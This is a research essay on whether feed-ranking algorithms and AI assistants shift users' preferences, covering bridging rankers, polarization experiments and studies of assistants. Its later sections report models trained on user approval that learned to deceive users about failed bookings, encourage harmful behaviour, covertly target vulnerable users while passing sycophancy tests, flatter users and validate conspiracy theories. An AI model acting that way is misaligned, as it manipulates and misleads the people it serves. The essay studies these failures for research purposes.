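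The formula doesn't protect against an influence that moves everyone in the same direction. Suppose both sides at first give a mistaken note an average of 0.6. Its intercept is 0.3, which is too low for X to display it. A myth then spreads on both the left and the right, and a new note with the same wording gets 0.8 from both. The new note's intercept is 0.5, so X displays it. The scores would be the same if both sides had learned something true. If people had become more generous towards all notes, the overall mean would rise instead of the intercept, but a shift in favour of particular content raises the intercept of notes with that content.

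The Community Notes algorithm has no incentive to influence raters, because it only scores ratings that people have already given and doesn't plan how to get better ones, but note writers do. X now shows its best AI writers how people rated their notes so that they can improve. An AI writer that learns from this feedback will learn whatever pleases both sides. That could mean finding better evidence, but if people of all political views trust a confident tone and a long list of links, it could also mean supplying those. Ratings alone can't show which of these an AI writer has learned.

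A note of a sentence or two has limited power to change anyone's preferences, while a feed has much more. Many of the tastes a feed could encourage, such as a taste for gambling videos, have little to do with politics, so bridging between left and right would not make a recommender less likely to spread them.

Open data doesn't solve this problem either, because it lets outsiders search for accounts that vote together but doesn't show how people would have rated a note if they had never heard a myth. An independent accuracy check would help with notes. Mündges describes a proposal by European fact-checkers to verify notes before they appear, which could also let urgent notes appear without waiting for votes. Fact-checkers could catch an error that both sides share, but they have no comparable way to judge a change in what both sides enjoy.

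## What happens when whole feeds are ranked for agreement across divides?

Community Notes uses bridging only to choose notes, but Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn argue in *Bridging Systems* (2023) for ranking whole feeds by it. The paper opens with a passage in which the sociologist Chris Bail imagines a platform that gives people status for content with bipartisan appeal instead of for attacking their opponents.

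In an earlier policy brief, Ovadya argued that attention brings money and power, so engagement-based ranking helps divisive politicians and journalists succeed. According to the Ash Center's *Bridging-Based Ranking*, which summarizes the brief, a chronological feed doesn't solve the problem because it rewards whoever posts most. By 2023, Facebook and X had used the core logic of bridging, but not in their main feeds, according to Nieman Lab.

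Most field tests of such feeds measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually ask people to rate each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), then subtract one rating from the other.

### What counts as bridging?

The most direct method is to record who approves of each post. Facebook tested this on political comments, favouring those with positive reactions from a diverse group of users. According to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), users saw such comments as healthier and better for the community, and views of comments rose by 0.69%. CNetS, a research group at Indiana University, has designed a ranker that uses the range of political views among the people who engage with a post to estimate how diverse its audience is.

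A new post has no reactions to count, and outside researchers rarely have access to a platform's data. A language model can instead predict whether each side would approve. This is quick and works for any post, but the prediction depends on how the model represents a typical Democrat or Republican.

Classifiers for constructive language ignore approval altogether. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, trained a set of them on people's ratings of about 12,000 online comments. One ranker combines their scores as follows:

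score = B − ½P − ½T

B is the average of six scores for good qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. P covers divisive rhetoric such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and T covers insults, threats and other toxic language.

The following invented posts show how much the choice of method matters.

| Post | Liberals who approve | Conservatives who approve | Smaller share ÷ larger | Smaller share | Constructive language (0–1) |
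|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a rescued dog | 80% | 70% | 0.88 | 70% | 0.2 |
| Remark about parking rules | 5% | 5% | 1.00 | 5% | 0.3 |
| Joke insulting both parties' leaders | 50% | 45% | 0.90 | 45% | 0.0 |
| Personal story about an abortion | 60% | 20% | 0.33 | 20% | 0.9 |

Ranking posts by how balanced their approval is puts the parking remark first, although hardly anyone likes it. Ranking by the lower of the two sides' approval rates puts the dog video first, and ranking by language puts the abortion story first. The joke scores fairly well on approval even though it is insulting. Because the methods rank the same posts differently, a successful test of one is weak evidence for the others.

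### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 US presidential election. They chose three through a peer-reviewed competition and added two based on Jigsaw's classifiers. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the top posts in their feeds, typically up to 50, to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the feed appeared.

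The final sample consisted of 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. Of these, 2,729 were in a control group that saw the platforms' usual ranking, and the rest each had one of these rankers on all three platforms:

- *Uprank Bridging* sorted posts and comments by constructive language alone (B in the formula above).
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* sorted them by the whole formula.
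- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with other political posts that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets with a range of political leanings, on topics similar to those the user had already seen.

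The experiment ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Participants answered surveys when they joined, just before the election, and just before the January inauguration. By the last survey, they had been using the new rankers for roughly three to four months.

When the researchers pooled all five rankers, as they had planned in advance, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05). The index combines the thermometer ratings with answers about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues compare this to undoing two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization. The comparison makes the effect sound more certain than it is, because the thermometer result does not meet the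 usual standard for statistical significance (p < 0.1).

Participants seem to have become slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, by similar amounts, though neither change is significant on its own. General trust in people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, political knowledge or support for partisan violence. Participants reported a slightly worse experience of the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index that includes whether they had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world.

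Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The results for each ranker follow, with an asterisk marking those significant at p < 0.05.

| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
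| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Only two rankers significantly reduced polarization on their own, and neither ranked posts by approval from both parties. One, Add News, isn't a bridging method in any of the senses above. The other both rewarded constructive language and penalized outrage and insults. Rewarding constructive language alone had no significant effect. Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to Ovadya and Thorburn's proposal, had the smallest estimated effect.

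This result leaves open whether ranking by approval works. The 95% confidence interval for Diverse Approval runs from about −0.046 to +0.024, so its true effect could be as large as the estimates for the two successful rankers. The researchers also did not systematically check the language model's predictions of what each party would like, so the posts may have appealed to both sides less than predicted.

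Stray and colleagues are encouraged that all five estimates point in the same direction. However, all five rankers share a control group, so if polarization happened to rise in that group for unrelated reasons, every ranker would appear to reduce polarization.

The pooled figures for time also need care, because they seem to describe mainly the two Jigsaw-based rankers. They match the figures for those two to within a thousandth of a minute, whereas a simple average of all five rankers would be −0.29 minutes for Facebook, +0.13 for X and −0.12 for Reddit. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by about a sixth, but three of the other rankers apparently increased use of X by replacing or reordering posts that X's own algorithm had selected. Two of those increases were statistically significant. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can't assume its current feed is already the best compromise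 between business and social goals.

### Hiding hostility

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) took a narrower approach. They used a language model to find political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. For a week during the 2024 campaign, a browser extension moved these posts down the X feeds of some participants and added more of them to the feeds of others.

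The study's 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, reports results for the 1,256 people who completed the experiment. Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Both intervals come close to zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because the two effects were similar in size and opposite in direction. Neither change significantly affected time on X, reposts or likes, and about three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience.

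Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5-degree change as similar to this result. But Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties, which narrowed partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Together, the two experiments give better support for demoting hostile posts than for promoting posts with broad appeal.

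William Brady and colleagues tested a ranker with a related aim on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes how they assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", demoted toxic posts and posts from very frequent posters, and made constructive dialogue more likely to appear.

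Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based one increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% afterwards. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. The diversified feed contained less toxic content than the engagement-based one, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results might differ on a more politically mixed network.

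These results mainly concern what people see and how they perceive others. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders and polarization, similarly finds clearer evidence that design changes alter what people see than that they reduce polarization.

### Why did earlier changes to Facebook and Instagram have no effect?

The 2020 test of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram was one of several experiments by researchers working with Meta. Others removed reshared posts or showed people less from sources that shared their politics. None of these changes affected political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's introduction to an interview with Andy Guess, one of the researchers.

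The most likely explanation is that these changes did not specifically target hostile posts. Stanford University (2025) reports that Piccardi's team considers chronological ranking a blunt instrument. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* reports that Facebook's usual ranking showed people less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did, so chronological ranking may even have worked against the aim of reducing polarization. Showing people more posts from the other side may not help either if those posts attack them.

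Alternatively, the effects may be too small for most experiments to detect. Stray and colleagues had to pool five rankers to find a change of 0.027 standard deviations with reasonable confidence, and a slightly smaller change would have looked like no effect.

### Agreement on the issues

Bridging might also lead people to agree more about the issues themselves. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) tested this with a miniature social network. About 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts about six topics, such as gender-neutral bathrooms and whether the stock market would fall. Then 995 others gave their opinion on each topic, read three posts about it, and gave their opinion again. Different groups saw posts chosen in different ways, and the researchers measured whether opinions within each group moved closer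 together.

On the three topics with no factual answer, bridging produced more consensus than a personalized feed, which showed liberals and conservatives the posts most liked by their own side. When people who saw each feed were sampled at random and compared, bridging came out ahead 65% of the time. But it came out ahead only 35% of the time against a feed of randomly chosen posts. It also lost to a feed that showed everyone the posts with the most votes of any kind.

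The way the researchers computed bridging may be partly responsible. They picked the posts with the most balanced ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes, so a post that few people on either side liked could beat one that was popular with both. Participants also read only three posts, which is very little exposure. The clearest result was that readers of the personalized feed ended up with the least consensus and the least accurate predictions but rated its posts the most insightful, so a platform that relied on such ratings would have chosen the worst feed by both measures.

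### What might change if a whole platform switched?

The browser extensions could change only a small part of what people saw. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, participants' recorded use of the three platforms averaged about 8.5 minutes a day, though just over half had said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones.

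In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray gives two further reasons to expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone. First, people who are less polarized share less polarizing content, so the change could spread from user to user. Second, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write posts that did well under the new ranking, as some European parties did after Facebook's 2018 change.

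This kind of ranking might have some bad effects on creators. If compassion raises a post's score, people who sell things will learn to sound compassionate. Classifiers can also easily measure the wrong thing. Stray and colleagues dropped one meant to detect nuance because it mostly responded to the length of a comment. A platform that used actual approval from both sides would avoid some of these problems, but its feed might fill with uncontroversial posts, such as dog videos.

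Stray and colleagues also emphasize that a platform can keep a ranker running indefinitely. One-off interventions, such as a conversation or an advertisement, reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 degrees, but the effect wears off. A permanent change to the feed would plausibly have a lasting effect, though the experiment can't show whether the effect would grow, shrink or stay the same after the first few months. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, one of the researchers behind the miniature social network, warns in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) that a better algorithm has little value if people leave the platform.

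### Losing controversial topics

Posts about abortion or immigration are less likely to please both sides than posts about rescued dogs, so a feed that ranks everything by bridging may reduce hostility by showing people less about the subjects they disagree on. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues, in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, looked for this effect in data on 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. They found that a simple form of bridging could raise the quality of the top-ranked websites but also push down links about controversial topics.

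This is a serious drawback, since people need to hear about such topics to vote, and campaigners need to be able to raise them. Milli and colleagues suggest taking the topic into account when ranking. For example, a platform could reserve 5% of a feed for posts about abortion and fill that share with the ones that appeal most to both sides. The personal story in the earlier table would then compete with other posts about abortion instead of with the dog post.

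Diverse Approval already included a rough version of this remedy. It replaced political posts only with other political posts and kept at least 15% of posts political. But these rules protected only the overall amount of political content, so posts about school budgets could still have replaced posts about abortion.

Ranking within topics also leaves the platform to decide how much space each topic gets. If it uses engagement, it will again reward people for making a subject inflammatory, because doing so gets the whole topic more space. Fixed shares would avoid that but would be slow to respond to news. Letting users choose their own shares seems better than either, at least for those willing to do it.

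### Is reducing hostility a form of manipulation?

Ranking a feed to reduce hostility means trying to change how people feel, usually without their noticing. This looks uncomfortably like the influence that the methods in earlier sections are supposed to prevent.

None of the five rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had an influence incentive in the strict sense, because they scored posts by their content or source, not by how participants' feelings changed. However, a company that tried many rankers and kept whichever reduced polarization most would be selecting for influence over political attitudes.

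Defenders of these rankers can reply that every feed affects attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues made people colder towards the other party by adding a few hostile posts a day, and ranking by engagement can add such posts too. This is a good answer to those who think platforms should stay neutral by keeping their current feeds. But it doesn't show that warmer feelings are the right goal, since people may have good reason to feel cold towards a party that wants to take away their rights.

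Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it or enforce consensus. Changing how people treat their opponents is easier to justify than changing what they think about taxes or abortion, but the two are hard to separate in practice. Jigsaw's classifiers lower a post's score for moral outrage, so a campaigner who is angry about a real injustice may lose readers. Piccardi and colleagues include opposition to bipartisanship among their eight attitudes, although refusing to compromise is a legitimate political position. A post moves down only if it expresses at least four of the eight, which limits this problem.

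Ranking by users' actual approval would give designers less power over which views succeed. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (Peng and Grimmelmann, 2024) argues that using bridging to promote corrections shifts discretion from platforms to users and respects people's autonomy. It also describes a free-speech tradition that holds that the power to shape public debate is dangerous even when it is used well. Bridging reduces that power but doesn't remove it, since someone must still decide which divides count. A feed that bridges left and right may do nothing for people whose main disagreement is with the leaders of both parties.

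Proposals differ on who should decide what a platform's ranking rewards. Ovadya proposes "platform democracy", in which the people a platform affects would decide. Jason Burton, who led the study of the miniature social network, suggests that regulation may be needed because companies may see ranking for agreement across divides as bad for business, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*. But a political party usually runs the government, so a law requiring feeds to make people feel warmer toward parties would be open to obvious abuse.

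The simplest answer is to let each user decide. Members of Stray's team are building tools that would let Bluesky users choose or create feeds of this kind. Someone who picks a calmer feed, knowing what it is for, directs the change and can reverse it. This meets the main conditions Ammann proposes for legitimate influence. But the people who pick it may be those who were least hostile to begin with.

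Ovadya would instead make bridging the default. That would reach many more people, but few users change a default, so whoever set it would in effect decide for most of them. A platform could at least tell users what the ranking is for and ask, after a few months, whether they want to keep it. Stray and colleagues asked participants about their feelings towards both parties, their well-being and their experience of each platform, but did not ask whether they approved of a feed designed to change those feelings.

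## Do AI assistants shift what their users want?

Unlike a feed, which chooses among posts that people have already written, an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini writes its own replies. Randomized experiments give fairly good evidence that assistants modestly change what users say they prefer. Simulations show that training on user approval can reward manipulation, and a live test shows that it rewards at least some cruder tricks. But nobody has shown that such rewards have changed real users' preferences.

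### Beyond a fixed catalogue

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to favour replies that score well. Part of the score often comes from people's approval, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained an assistant on users' heart reactions, and cites recommenders' use of clicks and likes as inspiration. Assistants also adapt to individual users, who may come back every day for months.

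A recommender can only show existing items, which a platform can score in advance, but an assistant composes a new reply every time, so nobody can list its options beforehand. It can also answer objections, which a video can't. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgments shifted them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. It also cites research in which conversations with a language model durably weakened belief in conspiracy theories. An assistant that could convert Bob, the imaginary user from the earlier example, might therefore also be able to reverse the change.

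Many assistants remember facts about the user and use them in later conversations. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested how this affects sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They gave 14 models messages from fictional users whose claims called for a challenge or at least a qualification. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message made inappropriate agreement 7 percentage points more common on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Adding a different person's profile made little difference. Real profiles are often sparser and less accurate, so the effect in everyday use may be smaller.

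When assistants act for their users, they can also lead them to act against their preferences without changing those preferences. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated classifiers to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Some users had it script their messages to romantic interests over 50 or more exchanges, down to the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. In about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

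### A month of daily conversations

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest experiment, conducted with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to receive personal prompts, receive non-personal prompts or choose their own topics. At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick both a chatbot and a human.

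| Topics | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points in the personal group and fell by 1.2 in the non-personal group. All three groups used ChatGPT daily, so familiarity with it doesn't explain the difference. In the open-ended group, whose use was closest to ordinary use, the share rose by 9.5 points.

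Dropout weakens the comparison. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the analysis includes only 981, mostly because the others missed tasks or surveys. The groups also differed on the first day by more than random assignment would usually produce in groups of this size. This may be because people who disliked confiding in a chatbot were more likely to quit if they had to do it every day. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences and still found that the odds of choosing AI were three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal one. But the adjustment can't rule out that those who stayed were also more open to changing their minds. The study didn't measure whom participants actually turned to, or whether the change lasted beyond day 28.

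It is also unclear how much of this is a change in what people want. Someone who finds ChatGPT a better listener than expected may want the same thing as before and now know another place to get it. In two shorter experiments by the same team, people who talked to an AI for five minutes rated its emotional support about 1.1 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. The fall in the share choosing a human is harder to explain this way, since people learned nothing new about their friends from their month with ChatGPT.

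In those shorter experiments, participants talked about an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Shi and colleagues conclude that such choices are path-dependent, meaning each experience makes people more likely to choose the same kind of partner again.

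However, their counts of initial choices suggest that most of the effect came from talking to a stranger. Before the conversation, 67.7% of the people who went on to talk to an AI had wanted one, and that share rose by only about 2 points. Among those who talked to a stranger, the share wanting an AI fell by about 17 points, from 62.2%. This comparison is rough because the wording of the question changed slightly. People found the strangers much less judgmental than they had expected, which may have made human company more attractive.

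### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

Rahman and colleagues looked for changes in broader values. In each of three rounds, 200 American adults read a real request for advice, wrote a reply and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. One request came from someone choosing between taking a better job in another city and staying where their partner preferred to live. In the second round, 150 participants discussed the request with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written passage about the request. The researchers had told the assistants to help people reason, without recommending a decision or advocating any values.

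The main measure was personal focus, the weight people give to their own interests relative to their social obligations:

personal focus = (4O + 3E)/7 − (5C + 5T)/10

O is openness to change, E is self-enhancement (such as achievement and power), C is conservation (such as tradition and security) and T is self-transcendence (such as caring for others). Each is the person's average rating on a six-point scale, minus their average across all the questions.

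Compared with the passage, the conversations raised personal focus by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini (roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations). Most of the change came from higher ratings for self-enhancement. In the third round, which involved no AI, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08 and no longer statistically significant. About a third of this narrowing occurred because scores kept rising in the control group, and the rest because they fell in the groups that had talked to an assistant.

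The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading the passage, so extra time to think may account for some of the effect. The control group also read AI-written text, so the experiment can't show how people would have answered without any AI. The dilemmas were other people's, and conversations about one's own life might have a larger effect, or a smaller one if people are surer of what they want in their own lives.

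A temporary shift can still matter if someone accepts a job before it fades. But the shift may have less to do with what a person prefers than with which considerations are on their mind. The shift also doesn't suggest an influence incentive, since assistants from three companies moved people in the same direction despite instructions to stay neutral. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the assistants share a bias towards the individualistic values of rich Western countries, but did not test this.

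### What does approval reward?

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that training on user feedback can produce manipulation. The researchers repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users. The model learned to encourage drug use when simulated users were tempted by drugs, because those users rewarded encouragement. It learned to claim that failed flight bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error. It also learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme.

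In these three cases, the model exploited what users already wanted or didn't know. The fourth case is closer to an influence incentive. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and tended to rate later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic, since they wrote the enjoyable outcome into the simulation.

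In their most worrying result, the model learned to target the few users who would reward harmful encouragement. These were only 2% of the simulated therapy users, and the model recognized them from their background and treated everyone else well. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity then detected nothing unusual. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of booking instead. Training looked only one or two steps ahead in all of these experiments.

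Han and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence from real users. They studied the hearts that users gave the Meta assistant's replies, which only about one in a thousand replies received. They chose this signal partly because new users who gave more hearts were more likely to be active in their second week. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and added its predictions to rewards for helpfulness and safety, much as a feed adds up predicted likes and replies. In a live test, they then compared three versions of the assistant.

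| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The assistant became more cheerful, and heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. It also began ending conversations unnecessarily, because people often give a heart when they say goodbye. This raised approval without changing what anyone wanted. A system will presumably learn such shortcuts before slower strategies that work by changing people, and engineers can easily notice when an assistant ends conversations too often.

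*Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimized for well-being, argues that sycophancy is a predictable result of rewarding approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker link in three collections of human judgments about replies. People preferred the more agreeable reply in all three, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest when the user was right and agreeing was therefore appropriate.

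When users made false moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own questions. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators from five countries to study diverse values. The datasets differ in many other ways, but the difference fits the concern that people are poor judges of replies about their own lives.

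Developers also use language models instead of users to judge replies, but this can still reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning agreement. Its criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". The researchers then trained a small model on criteria for 20 values they had chosen as likely to encourage sycophancy. It agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for versions trained on the opposite criteria. With randomly chosen values, the effect was sometimes reversed.

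Even when training clearly rewards agreeing with users, that is different from rewarding changes to their preferences. A sycophantic assistant may instead cause lock-in, where people keep views they would otherwise have dropped. Comparing users' views before and after they use the assistant would not reveal this effect.

### From training to real users

The clearest public case of user feedback changing a deployed assistant is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

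OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. These included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes involving memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Similarly, when a company adds an engagement term to a feed's ranking formula, the quality terms lose influence. OpenAI observed that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so in general. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a test of each change's contribution.

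OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company sided with the users and released it. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It had in effect selected a model by user approval, as platforms select rankers by engagement.

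The episode is good evidence that rewarding approval can make a deployed assistant more sycophantic. It provides little evidence about users' preferences, which nobody measured during the few days the update was live. The model could also earn its reward without changing those preferences, because many people already give flattery a thumbs-up.

Sharma and colleagues come closer to linking users' approval with changes in the users themselves. They looked for conversations with Claude that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left value judgments or personal decisions to Claude. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies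 also sometimes favoured the riskier reply.

In about 50 cases, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, and some ended relationships or confronted people as a result. Most still believed the theories at the end of the conversation. Like Bob, they might well have approved of what had happened to them, so a system trained on approval would have counted these conversations as successes.

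The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell how much of a belief the user had held beforehand. They found no confirmed case in which Claude had distorted someone's values, but their method could find one only if the user recognized the distortion and said so in the same conversation. The higher approval ratings show what a reward based on them would favour, but not that such a reward caused Claude's replies.

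Combining the designs of two of these studies would test the connection. Han and colleagues compared versions of one assistant that differed only in how much training rewarded approval, but they counted hearts and didn't ask users what they wanted. Shi and colleagues asked people about their preferences before and after a month of use, but everyone used the same model. A company could randomly assign consenting users to versions like Han's for several months and ask them questions like Shi's before and after. If preferences shifted more with the approval-trained version, the company could check whether the users whose preferences changed also gave more approval. If they didn't, the shift would more likely be a side effect than something the training had rewarded.

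## Which of these methods could work for AI assistants?

Methods that use conversation and written rules carry over to AI assistants more easily than methods that need a fixed catalogue or a formula for how tastes change. Developers of assistants have two advantages over operators of feeds, because an assistant can ask users what they meant and its developer can describe in ordinary language how it should behave. But an assistant composes its own replies and can argue, so nobody can score its options in advance.

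### Measuring what an assistant changes

To adapt the 2022 penalty on preference shifts to assistants, a developer could have a language model play a user with a profile of views and wishes. The developer would ask this simulated user what they want before and after talking to the assistant in training, then do the same for that user under a baseline. The difference between the two changes would be subtracted from the assistant's reward.

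Researchers already train assistants on simulated conversations for other purposes. For *CollabLLM* (2025), Shirley Wu and colleagues had a simulated user continue a conversation after each candidate reply, then scored the reply by how those continuations went. A clarifying question scores low by itself but often leads to a better result, so the model learned to ask more of them. In a test with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Training with simulated users can evidently produce habits that real people like, but satisfaction and time can't show whether anyone's preferences changed.

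Adding a penalty to this kind of training would be easy, but the penalty depends on predictions of how people will change, and there is little reason yet to trust them. Language models made such predictions unreliably in Li and Ji's tests. Training would also push the assistant to exploit any errors in the simulated user. If flattery sways real people more than it sways the simulated user, the penalty for flattery will be too small and the assistant will use more of it.

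Surveying real users removes the need for a simulator. A company could randomly assign consenting users to two versions of an assistant and ask them every month, for example, whom they would turn to with a personal problem. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the versions, the company would need about 1,600 people per version. A difference of 0.03 would require about 17,000, which is still a tiny share of a large assistant's users. But a monthly answer can't show which of several hundred replies caused a change, so surveys are better suited to deciding whether to release a version than to training one.

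The survey itself may change the preferences it measures. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people often form a preference while answering a question about it, and that wording and order affect the result. If a company asks someone every month about confiding in a chatbot, that person may begin to think of it as normal. Surveying some participants only at the end would show how large this effect is.

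Whether a developer detects a shift can depend on the baseline. A baseline without an assistant is hard to define, because a person without ChatGPT might ask a friend, search the web or open a rival's app. A neutral assistant seems more practical as a baseline. But in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, three assistants told to stay neutral all shifted people's values in the same direction and by similar amounts, so a developer who used a competitor's assistant as the neutral baseline would have missed most of the effect.

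### A penalty on words

Developers commonly train assistants with a penalty that looks as if it might already do this job. During reinforcement learning, they subtract a charge for straying from a reference model, usually the version that existed before this stage of training. The assistant then maximizes the average of

r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / πᵣₑf(y|x)]

In this formula, x is the conversation, y is the reply, r is the reward, and π and πᵣₑf are the probabilities that the new model and the reference model assign to y. β sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty keeps the text fluent and makes it harder for the model to find strange replies that score well.

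Suppose someone asks whether to leave their partner. The reference model recommends leaving half the time and staying half the time, in otherwise identical replies. A new model that always recommends leaving has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. Another model keeps the reference model's even split but writes in a chattier style, and at each of 200 words it picks one that the reference would have picked only half the time, for a divergence of about 139. The penalty for the change of tone is 200 times the penalty for the change of advice, because it depends on how unlikely the words are under the reference model rather than how they affect the reader.

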